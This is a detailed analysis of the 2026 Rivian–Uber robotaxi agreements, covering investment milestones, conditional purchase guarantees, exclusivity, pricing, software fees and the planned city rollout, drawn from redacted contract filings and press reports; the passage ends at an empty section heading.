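Rivian and Uber must agree on prices for the next phase of purchases, a further 40,000 robotaxis that Uber could buy from 2030, within a year of reaching one of the later milestones. That milestone's requirements include "proven autonomy quality". The companies would presumably want a price by 2030, so the milestone probably falls in 2029 or earlier and could be Milestone 3 or Milestone 4.

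The legible part of the framework agreement mentions only Milestone 4 by number. After completing it, Rivian must make commercially reasonable efforts to ensure that the cars it supplies can be approved for use in, or imported into, the markets where Uber deploys them. A requirement about imports would be premature before Rivian had a working service in the United States, so Milestone 4 probably comes after the American launch planned for 2028.

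Reaching a milestone may also shift work from Rivian to Uber. Under the framework agreement, Rivian starts with certain responsibilities, all redacted, and must hand them over to Uber no later than "the achievement of" a redacted event. The contracts use the same phrase for milestones, so reaching one might relieve Rivian of some operating costs as well as bring in money. But the event could be something else, such as one of the six deployment phases that Rivian redacted.

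| Milestone | Payment | Status in early December 2026 | Likely content (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | Paid in the second quarter | Signing of the contracts |
| 2 | Probably $250 million | Rivian expected to reach it by the end of 2026 | Building or testing production-intent vehicles |
| 3 | Probably part of the last $700 million | No known announcement | Possibly proven autonomy quality |
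| 4 | Probably part of the last $700 million | No known announcement | A stage after the American launch |
| 5 | Probably part of the last $700 million | No known announcement | Unknown |

Rivian doesn't seem to have to reach the milestones in numerical order. Each tranche has its own closing, and no legible clause makes one closing depend on another, so Rivian could perhaps reach Milestone 3 before Milestone 2.

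### The $250 million tranche

Rivian reported on 30 April that it expected the next tranche from Uber, $250 million, later in 2026. That leaves $700 million for the last three milestones, an average of about $233 million each.

Rivian's forecast may have weakened slightly since April, when the company expected the investment itself in 2026. By 29 October, Scaringe expressed confidence only in reaching the milestone in 2026, not in being paid. However, the headline of Sriram and Roy's article referred to funding by the end of the year, and Tessier (2026), in *Rivian : 250 M$ d’Uber attendus et un R2 qui décolle*, wrote on 5 November that Rivian was confident of unlocking the $250 million by then. Scaringe may have been speaking loosely.

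Scaringe also told Sriram and Roy that Rivian was "right on time" against its internal plan, which may not match the deadline in the contract. His confidence deserves some weight, because he presumably knows the test and the latest results, and Rivian makes the first decision on whether it has passed. But without the criteria, nobody outside the companies can judge how demanding the milestone is.

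By early December, neither company was known to have announced that Rivian had reached the milestone or that SMB had confirmed or paid for it. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence of a delay. Under the subscription agreement, Rivian needs written consent from Uber and SMB before announcing that it has reached a milestone, unless the law or stock exchange rules require the announcement. The companies can usually repeat earlier announcements without new consent, but they agreed to treat every milestone as new information. Rivian could have sent its notice in November and still be waiting for SMB's answer.

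Little time remains for a payment in 2026. Under the standard timetable, a closing on 31 December would require SMB to confirm the milestone, and every other condition to be met, by Wednesday 23 December. The companies can agree in writing on a different closing date. Unless they do, Rivian could receive the money in 2027 even if Scaringe is right about the milestone.

If SMB pays in December and takes shares, the shares should appear in Uber's next Form 13F, due in mid-February 2027. At an average price of $13.54, Uber's holding would grow by about 18.5 million shares. If SMB takes warrants instead, Rivian's annual accounts may be the first public evidence of the payment.

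## The 10,000 robotaxis and the 40,000 that may follow

Besides investing in Rivian, Uber has agreed to buy cars from it. The companies announced purchases of 10,000 and 40,000 robotaxis without promising either. The framework agreement adds a third purchase, whose size Rivian redacted, and labels all three "guarantees". Uber's duty to buy the first 10,000 robotaxis is firmer than the announcement suggested, although it depends on conditions that the public can't read. Uber has no duty yet to buy the other 40,000.

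### Expectations, options and guarantees

If Uber merely expected to buy 10,000 robotaxis and bought 3,000, Rivian would have no claim against it, because an expectation is only a forecast. An option to purchase, or only to negotiate, doesn't oblige Uber to buy anything either. Under a purchase guarantee, Uber has to buy the vehicles, and Rivian could sue if it didn't. If the guarantee is conditional, Uber's obligation to buy begins only when the conditions are met.

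Uber and Rivian's press release describes the purchase of the first 10,000 vehicles as an expectation, but under the framework agreement that Rivian filed, Uber "will be required to purchase" them if certain conditions are met. The press release is weaker perhaps because the lawyers wanted wording that allowed for those conditions. Bloomberg Government's report that Uber "will buy" the vehicles is close to the contract but omits the conditions.

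Another difference is that the announcement gives the 40,000 as a maximum ("up to"), while the contract gives it as a minimum ("no less than").

| Vehicles | Announcement | Framework agreement | Before Uber has to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4-capable R2s, number redacted | Not mentioned | Guarantee of "up to" the redacted number | Rivian meets a redacted condition and no exception applies |
| 10,000 robotaxis (Phase 1) | Expected purchase | Guarantee | Rivian meets a redacted condition and no exception applies |
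| 40,000 robotaxis (Phase 2) | Option to purchase, or to negotiate the purchase of, up to 40,000 | Guarantee of at least 40,000, with terms still to be agreed | As for Phase 1, and Uber has completed Phase 1 and agreed volumes and a price with Rivian |

A different clause of the contract gives Uber something like a true option. Uber may purchase robotaxis from Rivian, or name fleet partners that may purchase them, but doesn't have to. Rivian redacted the number of robotaxis this right covers.

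### A first batch of R2s

The first guarantee wasn't in the announcement. Once Rivian satisfies a redacted condition, Uber is to buy R2s that have Level 4-capable hardware and driving systems but aren't yet robotaxis. The companies can convert them later by adding the remaining equipment. The contract gives no purpose for these cars, but they seem likely to be used for testing and for early service with an employee on board.

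Uber couldn't have met this guarantee with the R2s that Rivian sold in the summer of 2026, because they lacked the robotaxi's sensors and chips. New hardware alone may not be enough, since the contract also requires a Level 4-capable driving system.

"Guarantee" overstates this promise. Uber "will purchase up to" a certain number of R2s by a certain date. Under a literal reading, a buyer who promised to buy up to 1,000 cars could buy only ten and still keep the promise. But judges and arbitrators usually avoid readings that make a promise worthless, and a redacted passage may set a minimum.

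The contract is unclear about whether any R2s count towards the 50,000 robotaxis. It describes the 50,000 as "additional" to the R2s, so if Uber bought 1,000 R2s first, the total would be 51,000. However, the clause on early purchases only prevents Uber's total from falling below 50,000, which may mean that some R2s can count towards that number, perhaps after conversion.

### The conditions on Phase 1

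Uber owes nothing under Phase 1 until Rivian has met another redacted condition, which may or may not be one of the five milestones that release investment money.

Even after Rivian meets the condition, any of the seven redacted exceptions could excuse Uber from buying robotaxis. The companies assess each exception for a "Forecast Window", a term with no public definition that probably means the period covered by one of Uber's purchase forecasts. An exception could therefore apply in one window and not in the next. The public text doesn't specify whether Uber would have to make up the missed purchases later. For example, if an exception excused Uber from buying 2,500 robotaxis in one window and Uber never had to make them up, Phase 1 would shrink to 7,500 vehicles. If Uber did have to make them up, the exception would only delay the purchase.

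Whether any exception depends on Uber's judgment matters even more. If Uber could refuse cars because a city looked unprofitable, the Phase 1 guarantee would be worth little more to Rivian than an option for Uber to buy. But if the exceptions covered only failures by Rivian, such as cars that drove worse than agreed, the guarantee would be close to a firm order once Rivian had a working robotaxi.

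In its Form 8-K summary, Rivian says Uber has committed to buy a minimum number of vehicles during specified periods, but doesn't mention the exceptions. It says the companies will determine the volume and price through procedures in the contracts, but it redacted the whole clause on the procedure for the robotaxi guarantee.

### Why Phase 2 is not yet an order

For Phase 2, the companies still have to agree on how many robotaxis Uber must buy and at what price. The total must be at least 40,000, and Uber would have to buy them after completing Phase 1. The contract also gives a yearly minimum, which Rivian redacted, but describes it only as the companies' expectation.

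After Rivian reaches one of the later milestones, the companies have a year to agree on the price. If they don't, a "Phase 2 Nullification Event" occurs. The framework agreement refers to the vehicle production agreement for the definition of this event, but the definition isn't in the readable text. It is probably in the "Fleet Purchase Terms", an attachment to the production agreement that Rivian didn't publish. The name suggests that Phase 2 would be cancelled and Phase 1 would continue, but the consequences are redacted and could affect other parts of the deal.

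California law, which governs the contract, helps explain why the companies defined such an event. Under section 2305 of the state's Commercial Code, a buyer and a seller can make a binding sale without settling the price, and a court can set a reasonable one. The rule doesn't apply if they intended to be bound only once they agreed on a price. The nullification clause makes that intention fairly clear, so Rivian probably couldn't ask an arbitrator to set a price for 40,000 robotaxis and make Uber pay it.

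Either company can therefore prevent Phase 2 by rejecting the other's price. If Rivian's system were among the best by then, Rivian could ask for more, and Uber would have a stronger reason to pay. If it lagged behind, Uber could let the deadline pass and order from another supplier, such as Lucid. Because the deadline depends on the milestone rather than on the end of Phase 1, the companies may have to agree on a price before they know what the first 10,000 cars cost to run.

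The companies' announcement hints that they weren't counting on Phase 2. They expected to have deployed "thousands" of robotaxis by the end of 2031 if Rivian achieved every milestone. If Uber bought 10,000 in Phase 1 and another 8,000 a year from 2030, it would have 26,000 by then. "Thousands" could be loose wording, or the companies may expect Phase 1 to last into the 2030s.

Rivian could probably build the cars. If Uber bought 40,000 evenly from the start of 2030 to March 2036, when the contract's first ten years end, it would take about 6,400 a year. Rivian produced 19,751 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, according to 雷, so a year of Uber's purchases would equal roughly one month's output at that rate.

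### Buying late and buying early

If Uber misses its purchase targets for reasons that lie with Rivian, the contract requires the companies to discuss in good faith whether to extend, defer or change the schedule. Its examples of such reasons are regulatory delays, factory or supply problems, and unforeseen safety issues. The companies don't have to agree, and any change needs written approval through the steering committee, so either side can refuse.

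Uber would still have a defence if the talks failed, because under ordinary contract law Rivian could hardly claim damages from Uber for not buying cars Rivian hadn't built. A disagreement about causes would be harder to resolve. Suppose a city approved the robotaxi six months late, partly because Rivian submitted poor test data and partly because Uber's depot lacked a permit. The contract provides for talks only about causes within Rivian's "reasonable remit". Weak demand for rides is not among the contract's examples and would be hard to fit into that phrase.

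This clause is an indirect clue to what the seven exceptions cover. If they excused Uber whenever Rivian's factory or a regulator caused a delay, Uber would have had little need for a right to talks. The exceptions may cover longer delays or different problems.

The production agreement also has a force majeure clause, which excuses a company while events beyond its control, such as wars, strikes or government actions, prevent it from performing. The clause doesn't excuse payment, though Uber might argue that placing an order is different from paying for one. But the purchase guarantees are in the framework agreement, which has no legible force majeure clause and prevails where the two contracts conflict.

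If Uber buys more robotaxis than it has to, the surplus reduces the number it must buy in later years, starting with the next one. In the invented example below, Uber has to buy 8,000 robotaxis a year for five years but buys 18,000 in the first.

| Year | Original duty | Purchases if Uber buys 18,000 in year 1 and then only what it must |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
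| 4 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The surplus of 10,000 cancels all of Uber's required purchases for year 2 and a quarter of those for year 3. This lets Uber pause right after a large purchase, when it presumably needs to, but could leave Rivian without orders for a year. If the surplus counted against the last years instead, Rivian would have steadier work, but Uber would have to keep buying cars it might not need yet. Surplus purchases in Phase 1 work the same way, so Uber could buy quickly without increasing its total commitment.

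The companies may also agree on a ramp-up period with lower volumes at first. The contract doesn't specify one.

### Forecasts and orders

Uber is to order robotaxis in two steps. It first sends Rivian a forecast listing the markets where it wants to use the vehicles, how many it wants, the delivery dates and the applicable prices. Uber or a fleet partner then issues purchase orders. In many supply contracts, the next few months of a forecast are binding and the rest is for planning. This contract may work the same way, but the details are in the unpublished Fleet Purchase Terms.

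Rivian has to make each robotaxi comply with the rules of the jurisdiction for which Uber ordered it, so Uber can't order 10,000 identical vehicles and decide later whether they go to Florida or Europe. Rivian also has to deliver each robotaxi within the market where it will run, unless the companies agree otherwise. The deployment plan for that market should name the delivery locations, so Uber would probably sign the plan before it ordered cars for a city.

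By early December 2026, Uber wasn't known to have ordered any robotaxis from Rivian.

Rivian may stop making the R2, and the robotaxi with it, during the ten-year contract. This could well happen, because carmakers often replace a model sooner than that. Rivian would have to give advance notice and, if Uber asked, negotiate in good faith about continuing production. The production agreement also covers the case in which Rivian can't continue, has no alternative at the same price, and Uber can't reach its guaranteed volume before production ends, but Rivian redacted what would happen then. Uber probably wouldn't have to keep buying cars that Rivian no longer made, but the clause might let it place a large final order or apply its purchase commitment to a successor model.

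### The price of a robotaxi

Neither company has disclosed the price of the robotaxi, which the production agreement lists in an unpublished schedule. The schedule also contains a "Robotaxi Upfits Price" for the self-driving hardware and other added equipment, so Uber may pay one amount for the R2 and another for the equipment. Rivian must keep complete records on this equipment, and a redacted passage after that requirement may let Uber audit them. An audit would make sense if Uber's price depended on Rivian's costs, but no unredacted clause confirms that it does.

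Tax credits could lower the real price. The production agreement specifies which company gets the buyer's credits and which gets the manufacturer's, but Rivian redacted those details.

Uber also negotiated a most-favoured-customer clause, usually called a most-favoured-nation clause by lawyers, in which a seller promises a buyer terms at least as good as those it gives others. If Rivian charged Uber $60,000 for a robotaxi and sold a comparable one to another company for $55,000, Uber could ask for the lower price. The clause covers only the first robotaxis that Uber or its fleet partners buy, up to a redacted number, and has six redacted exceptions. It is unclear which customers count, or whether Uber would get a refund on cars it had already bought.

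Uber may have trouble enforcing this protection. The production agreement gives Uber no right to inspect records about Rivian's other customers, so it might not learn of a cheaper sale. The clause may also have little effect at first, because Rivian can't sell these vehicles to Uber's direct competitors during the exclusivity period and may have few other buyers.

### A recurring fee for the driving software

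Uber or its fleet partner must keep paying for the Level 4 driving software and updates in each robotaxi it owns. The contract calls this charge the "recurring automated driver" (RAD) fee. Rivian redacted the formula, so the fee could be a fixed sum per month, a charge per mile or something else.

The fee structure matters because a robotaxi's earnings vary from day to day. In an example with invented rates, if Uber paid $500 a month per car, it would owe as much for an idle car as for a busy one. If it paid ten cents a mile instead, it would still owe $500 for a car that drove 5,000 miles in a month, but it would owe nothing for an idle car, so Rivian would share the loss from weak demand.

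The fee schedule covers the first R2s and the Phase 1 robotaxis for the life of each car. So Rivian can't simply write a new schedule for those cars once Uber depends on them, though the redacted terms might include annual increases. The schedule doesn't cover the 40,000 Phase 2 cars, so the talks on those may have to settle the software fee as well as the purchase price.

Rivian could have a third source of income from each car. The deployment plan for a market may include a "Fare Addendum", which might give Rivian part of the fares passengers pay there. Uber alone sets those fares.

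### What the orders could bring in

Any estimate of Rivian's revenue from these cars depends on an assumed price. In the table below, the lowest price, $45,000, is roughly the planned starting price of an ordinary R2, according to Quartr's *Rivian Automotive (RIVN) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The middle price is a guess. The highest, $80,000, is close to Rivian's revenue per vehicle in the third quarter, based on the $1.55 billion in car sales and 19,248 deliveries that 雷 reports.

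| Assumed price | 10,000 robotaxis (Phase 1) | 40,000 robotaxis (Phase 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $450 million | $1.8 billion |
| $60,000 | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
| $80,000 | $800 million | $3.2 billion |

The robotaxi will probably cost more than the cheapest R2 because it has lidar, more computing power and equipment for passengers, but Uber may get a volume discount.

At $60,000 a car, Phase 1 would bring in less than half of the $1.25 billion that Uber may invest. Spread over two years, it would add about 5% to Rivian's car sales at the third-quarter rate. The orders would matter much more if Phase 2 went ahead. The added revenue might not bring a profit, since Rivian was still losing money on each car it sold in autumn 2026.

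The software fee could change this. At the invented rate of $500 a month per car, 10,000 cars would bring Rivian $60 million a year. Over five years that is $300 million, half of what Rivian would get from selling the cars at $60,000 each. Much of it might be profit, because supplying finished software to another car costs little, though Rivian would still have to maintain and improve it.

### Who may own the cars

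The contract leaves open whether Uber or its fleet partners buy the robotaxis. A fleet partner may buy or lease the cars, or only provide services for cars that someone else owns. Each deployment plan should settle who owns the cars in its market. Uber could own the fleet in one city, while in another a leasing company owned the cars and a local operator cleaned and charged them.

The contract allows Uber to own the cars, and so bear the risks that Mathews described, but doesn't require it to. Uber appears to want others to finance part of its fleets. According to Longport's notes on the August earnings call, *UBER (Trans): $10bn AV bet; buybacks yield to M&A for now*, management is developing investment vehicles that would use outside capital so that the fleets don't overload Uber's balance sheet.

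The same notes mention "take-or-pay" commitments to carmakers, under which the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't take delivery. These commitments include buying 120,000 vehicles over several years, but the notes don't make clear whether any of them are Rivian's robotaxis. No legible clause in the Rivian contracts requires Uber to pay for cars it doesn't take.

A fleet partner's purchases probably count towards Uber's guarantee, although the legible text of the guarantee names only Uber as the buyer. The framework agreement lets each company use contractors to perform its duties and makes that company responsible for what they do. If Uber had to buy 5,000 robotaxis and its partner bought only 3,000, Uber would presumably still have to buy the other 2,000.

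Rivian or its fleet partner might own some of the first cars. The legible text of the contract doesn't rule this out. It mentions fleet partners on Rivian's side as well, and provides for Rivian to hand certain operating duties to Uber over time.

If the framework agreement ended early, the fee schedule and some other terms would continue for vehicles "purchased by Uber", so that they could keep running on Uber's app. The legible text contains no such assurance for cars that a fleet partner bought. A lender would probably want the same assurance before financing a partner's fleet, because a robotaxi that lost its driving software would be worth little more than a used R2.

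## What exclusivity covers

Uber and Rivian's announcement described a fleet of R2 robotaxis "available exclusively through the Uber platform". The framework agreement is narrower than this wording suggests, because it bars Rivian from selling Level 4 vehicles to Uber's direct competitors only during an exclusivity period. Uber also has a right of first launch, which lets it start a Rivian robotaxi service in each new market before a competitor may. The contract has no legible clause on whether the cars Uber buys must stay on its app.

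Rivian redacted most of the terms that determine how far these restraints reach:

| Term | Legible | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity period | The sales ban starts on 18 March 2026 | How and when the period ends |
| "Uber Direct Competitor" | A company "primarily engaged" in a certain business | The business, and the whole of a second test |
| Right of first launch | Uber may launch before Rivian launches with a direct competitor | How long the right lasts, the length of Uber's head start, and what a "Market" is |
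| Rivian-run service (Section 2.5) | A ride or delivery network that Rivian operates without a direct competitor | The rest of the definition and nearly all the rules |
| Exceptions (Section 3.10.4) | There are six | All six |

### Cars on Uber's app

Uber decides where its own robotaxis operate, so it doesn't need a contract to keep them on its app. Bloomberg Government seems to have read the announcement this way, since it applied "exclusively" to the 10,000 vehicles that Uber or its fleet partners would buy.

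It is less certain whether exclusivity covers cars that a fleet partner owns. A leasing company with 500 robotaxis might want to offer them through Lyft, another American ride-hailing company, whenever Uber had few requests. The public text doesn't forbid this, though the deployment plan for the market or the partner's own contract with Uber probably would. The software should allow it, because Rivian intends to connect its vehicles to ride-hailing and delivery networks in general, not just Uber's.

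When Rivian described the deal again in its first-quarter results, it wrote that the robotaxis would be "available through the Uber platform" and left out "exclusively". It may simply have been shortening the sentence.

### The ban on sales to competitors

The ban took effect at signing, about two years before Rivian expects to have a robotaxi in service, so how much it hurts Rivian depends heavily on how the exclusivity period ends. If the period lasted three years from signing, it would expire in March 2029, perhaps only a year after the first launches. If the three years were counted from a launch in mid-2028, it would bind Rivian until mid-2031. The period could also end with an event, such as delivery of the 10,000th robotaxi, in which case Uber might be able to prolong it by buying slowly.

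The business that makes a company a direct competitor is presumably ride-hailing, and may include food delivery, since the agreement covers both. Lyft would then easily qualify, but Amazon probably wouldn't, because it earns most of its money elsewhere, even though it owns the robotaxi company Zoox. The second test is redacted, and it might cover companies like Amazon or list competitors by name. Amazon's status could matter to Rivian because Amazon buys its delivery vans. An earlier exclusivity arrangement for those vans has loosened, according to Quartr's *Rivian Automotive (RIVN) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The definition also affects takeovers, because Rivian may not assign the framework agreement to a direct competitor of Uber, and a change of control counts as an assignment.

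The wording of the ban leaves some gaps. It mentions only selling, while other clauses cover vehicles "sold or leased", so Rivian could argue that it may lease robotaxis to a competitor. It also applies only to "Company Vehicles", which the agreement defines as R2s with the Level 4 system, plus any other models both companies agree to in writing. Read literally, it would let Rivian sell Lyft a Level 4 R1 or delivery van. Scaringe said on the first-quarter earnings call that Rivian plans to put its driving technology in those vehicles (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

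On the same call, Scaringe said he saw opportunities to license Rivian's computer, sensors and driving model to other carmakers. The ban doesn't mention licensing, so a carmaker that licensed them could apparently sell its own robotaxis to Lyft.

Relying on these gaps would still be risky for Rivian. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and an arbitrator might not accept a lease that was effectively a sale. A redacted passage could also close any of the gaps.

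### Uber's head start in each market

While the sales ban lasts, competitors can't buy Rivian's robotaxis anywhere. The right of first launch also covers launches without a sale, for example if Rivian kept the cars and ran them on Lyft's app. The right may also outlast the ban.

Once the companies decide to launch in a market, Uber gets a set head start there before Rivian may sell vehicles to a direct competitor or launch with one. Rivian redacted this detail in the contract but disclosed it in its Form 8-K. Suppose the sales ban ended in 2030 and the head start was one year. If Uber launched in Chicago in January 2031, Rivian couldn't supply Lyft there until January 2032, but it could supply Lyft in cities where Uber's head start had ended.

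The Form 8-K mentions only Uber's direct competitors, so some coverage overstated this restraint. *Uber Aims to Further Fragment the Robotaxi Market with Rivian Deal*, from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, reported that Rivian must also wait before it opens its own robotaxi service in the same market.

The legible text doesn't define "launch" either. Rivian planned to run cars in San Francisco and Miami in late 2026 with safety drivers, who can take over from the driving system. If that counted as a launch, Uber's head start in both cities could expire before the first driverless ride. On the earnings call, Rivian's chief financial officer, Claire McDonough, said running these cars was the milestone that should release the next $250 million from Uber. The contract's less direct clues pointed to building or testing production-intent vehicles.

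### Four cases

Rivian may sell a Level 4 R2 to a private owner, because an ordinary car buyer isn't a competitor of Uber. The public text doesn't specify what the owner may do with the car afterwards, such as offering it on Lyft's app. Lyft could perhaps also buy used R2s from their owners, since the ban covers only sales that Rivian intentionally makes or authorises. Rivian redacted the definition of "Consumer", and the term appears nowhere else in the legible text, so one of the six exceptions may cover sales to consumers, possibly with limits on commercial use.

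Rivian would almost certainly break the contract if it sold robotaxis to Lyft during the exclusivity period, assuming Lyft meets the definition of a direct competitor. The public text doesn't show when Rivian could start selling to Lyft or whether any exception would allow it sooner. It is also unclear whether Rivian could supply an independent fleet company that worked with Lyft, because that company might not be a direct competitor and would launch the service instead of Rivian.

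It is harder to judge whether exclusivity restricts a ride service run by Rivian itself. The companies defined such a service separately, so they evidently considered that Rivian might start one, but neither the sales ban nor the right of first launch mentions it. Section 2.5 covers the subject, but Rivian redacted everything except an opening phrase about what the contracts don't otherwise require of Rivian. Section 3.10.4 exempts certain things from the first part of Section 2.5, which suggests that this part places a duty or a limit on Rivian, since a permission would hardly need exemptions. Rivian might have to wait before opening its service, keep it small, or offer the same cars on Uber's app. The word "exclusively" in the announcement is hard to reconcile with a separate Rivian app unless it refers only to the cars that Uber and its partners buy.

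The last case is a city where Uber hasn't launched, such as Denver. During the exclusivity period, Rivian can't sell robotaxis to Lyft for use there, because the unredacted text sets no geographic limit on the ban. Afterwards, Uber's right of first launch could still prevent Rivian from launching there with Lyft. The public text doesn't show what happens if Uber never uses this right. There is probably a deadline, because the agreement defines a period for the right in each market, but Rivian redacted its length. Without a deadline, Uber could keep Rivian's robotaxis off Lyft's app in Denver without offering any there itself.

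Uber's exclusivity also depends on what "Market" means. If it means a city, Uber would have separate rights in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If it means a state, a launch in San Francisco could start the exclusivity period for both cities.

### Uber's other suppliers

Uber hasn't promised to use only Rivian's robotaxis. Section 2.3 of the framework agreement lets both companies work with others, subject to the restraints in Section 3.10. The unredacted restraints bind only Rivian, whose Form 8-K describes the exclusivity arrangements as "in favor of Uber". The last sentence of Section 2.3 is redacted and could limit Uber, but nothing else in the public text suggests that it does. Section 2.4 lets each company build technology similar to the other's, so Uber is free to develop a competing driving system.

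Uber has used this freedom to work with many other autonomous vehicle companies. Zoox first put its vehicles on Uber in November 2026, joining more than 30 other autonomous partners, according to Singh in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*. 中财网's *Uber联手30余家企业 打造全球自动驾驶帝国* (2026), a Chinese report from August, also lists Waymo, WeRide, Baidu, Pony.ai, Wayve, Avride and May Mobility as partners. It puts Uber's order from Lucid at 35,000 vehicles, up from 20,000.

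Lucid's cars are Rivian's most direct competition. They began driverless tests in San Francisco in November (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*). Rivian's robotaxis are due there in 2028, so Lucid's could be on Uber's app more than a year earlier.

Uber must give Rivian's vehicles network infrastructure and user support at least as good as it gives any other autonomous partner. But this clause doesn't clearly cover how Uber divides ride requests among the robotaxis in a city. If a Lucid and a Rivian were equally close to a passenger, no readable clause would require Uber to send the Rivian half the time. Uber's conditional promise to buy vehicles protects Rivian better, because an owner loses money on idle cars.

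### Why Rivian might accept these terms

Uber wants exclusivity because it is helping to pay for Rivian's driving system, and Lyft could otherwise buy the result. Rivian makes both the car and the software, so one contract secures both. The Next Web points out that Uber's other large robotaxi project depends on two companies, Lucid and Nuro.

Uber also has reason to worry about robotaxi companies that could operate without it. The newsletter The Road to Autonomy thinks Uber is deliberately fragmenting the market so that Waymo and, soon, Tesla can't squeeze it out. It considers this the right strategy for Uber but is unsure whether the deal is right for Rivian. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber commits $10B to seek robo-taxi alternatives, criticizes Waymo* gives this interpretation some support, relaying a May report that Uber had publicly criticised Waymo, its partner, while backing Rivian,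 Lucid and Nuro.

Rivian's main benefit is access to Uber's passengers. When a Bank of America analyst asked on the earnings call whether the deal included any exclusivity, Scaringe didn't answer directly. He argued for launching "first with Uber" because a company that launches on its own needs enough cars to reach each customer within minutes.

In a city of 50 square miles with 20 idle cars scattered at random, for example, the nearest car is on average about 0.8 miles from a passenger in a straight line. Halving that distance takes four times as many idle cars. On Uber's app, human drivers and other robotaxis can serve the passengers that Rivian's cars can't reach quickly, so Rivian can start with a small fleet.

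Exclusivity also limits Rivian less than it would limit a company that made only robotaxis. In December 2025, Scaringe said Rivian would focus first on personally owned vehicles, which account for most miles driven in the United States (Fortune, 2025). The restrictions that can be read don't stop Rivian from selling self-driving cars to individuals.

The harm to Rivian's brand could be larger. Axios' *The branding risk facing new robotaxi makers* (2026) warns that Uber would control the customer relationship, data and pricing, while the cars could become interchangeable and passengers might barely associate them with their makers. Uber does control fares, but the companies will settle branding in each deployment plan.

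Axios may overstate Uber's control over data. Rivian redacted the whole section on data sharing, but the rules on security breaches require Uber to warn Rivian if an unauthorised person obtains vehicle or sensor data, and Rivian to warn Uber if the breach involves passenger or trip data. This suggests that Rivian keeps control of the recordings it needs to improve its driving system, while Uber keeps the information about its customers.

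Exclusivity may also conflict with Rivian's aim of earning high revenue per mile. RivianTrackr's *Rivian CEO Breaks Down the $1.25 Billion Uber Robotaxi Deal*, a summary of a Yahoo Finance interview, reports that this measure shaped the structure of the agreement. A robotaxi that can take requests from several apps should spend less time driving empty than one limited to Uber. Uber's larger pool of passengers may make up for this, but only if Uber sends Rivian's cars enough rides.

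Exclusivity could hurt Rivian most when it negotiates the price of the 40,000 later robotaxis with Uber. If exclusivity still applies then, Rivian can't threaten to sell those cars to Lyft, while Uber can threaten to buy from Lucid. If it has ended, Rivian can look for other buyers, although Uber's right of first launch might still delay those buyers in new markets.

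## The rollout planned for 2028 to 2031

Uber's rights in new markets matter only once Rivian has a robotaxi to launch there. The companies plan to start commercial service in San Francisco and Miami in 2028 and to reach 25 cities in the United States, Canada and Europe by the end of 2031. In early December 2026, Rivian was building ordinary R2s in volume, but customers couldn't yet get one with the robotaxi's sensors, and Rivian wasn't known to have tested the car on public roads without a person inside.

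### What the "five years" refers to

Bloomberg Government described a fleet that would be available "over the next five years", which is closer to the length of the investment than to the length of passenger service. Service would take up at most the last four of those years, and probably about three.

| Part of the deal | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's investment | March 2026 | 2031 |
| Service in San Francisco and Miami | 2028 | No end date announced |
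| Expansion to 25 cities | After the first launches | End of 2031 |
| Framework agreement | March 2026 | March 2036, unless the companies renew it or end it early |

Uber and Rivian gave the date for the 25 cities as "by 2031", "through 2031" and, most precisely, "by the end of 2031".

James Philbin, who runs Rivian's autonomy and AI work, expects Level 4 robotaxis in late 2028 (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian Point-to-Point “On Track” for Year End, Says Philbin*). A delay of a few months would push the first rides into 2029.

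In October, Scaringe told Sriram and Roy that driverless service would start in a couple of cities in 2028 and spread to roughly 25 over about 18 months. If the 18 months followed directly from a launch in late 2028, Rivian would reach 25 cities around the middle of 2030, a year and a half ahead of the announced date. He may have been giving an internal target, with the public date leaving room for delays. Or the 18 months might start only after a long trial in the first two cities, and the expansion could run from mid-2030 to the end of 2031. Sriram and Roy paraphrased him, so we can't tell from their wording which he meant.

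Adding 23 cities in 18 months would mean opening one every 24 days, and adding them over the three years from 2029 to 2031 would mean one every seven weeks. Either pace would be fast for a newcomer. Waymo started in Phoenix in 2017 and was operating in ten American cities by March 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive. It opened most of those cities after 2023, so its average pace since 2017 understates how fast a company can expand once its system works. Uber could also help Rivian move faster, since it already works with other robotaxi companies and expected to have autonomous vehicles in 15 cities by the end of 2026.

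The announcement sets no minimum size for a city's service, so a few dozen cars in one district could count. The companies expect "thousands" of unsupervised R2s by the end of 2031, which could mean an average of 100 per city with 2,500 cars or 400 with all 10,000 of the first phase. The announcement gives no completion date for the headline figure of up to 50,000.

### Adding a city

Each new market needs a deployment plan, but one plan may cover several markets, so the 25 cities may need fewer than 25 plans. Local subsidiaries may sign in place of Uber and Rivian, LLC, which then guarantee their subsidiaries' performance. If a plan conflicts with the framework agreement, the plan prevails, so the terms in one city could differ considerably from those in the published contract.

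Clauses in the framework agreement that Rivian filed suggest a sequence of steps for launching in a market, though the agreement doesn't give the full sequence. Uber names the market in a purchase forecast, and the joint steering committee includes the launch in its annual plan. The market also seems to need "Qualified Market" status, though Rivian redacted the requirements. The companies then negotiate the deployment plan, obtain permits and test the cars locally.

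One of the expected tests is "trip addressability validation". The contract doesn't define it, but it probably measures the share of requested trips in a city that the robotaxi could complete. Suppose Uber receives 10,000 requests a day in a city. If 2,500 start or end outside the robotaxi's area and another 1,500 need highways it can't use yet, it could serve 60% of them. The result would help Uber decide how many cars to send and which requests to leave to human drivers.

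For each deployment, Rivian must also design and carry out a safety plan or a supplement to an existing one. Uber probably has to approve the plan or supplement. Rivian redacted the sentence that would confirm this, but the next sentence requires the criteria "for such approval" to apply broadly to any autonomous vehicle on Uber's platform. Uber therefore couldn't easily set a harder safety test for Rivian than for Lucid or Waymo. The plan's required contents are in an exhibit that Rivian didn't publish.

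Outside the United States, the companies may need a local addendum to adapt the contract to matters such as privacy law, tax and export controls. Each deployment plan should include an incident response plan, presumably covering who stops the cars, who talks to the police and who informs the regulator after a crash.

By early December 2026, the companies weren't known to have signed a deployment plan for San Francisco, Miami or anywhere else. They could sign one without announcing it, because the contract generally requires both companies' consent to any publicity about a plan.

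### Who gets the permits and runs the cars

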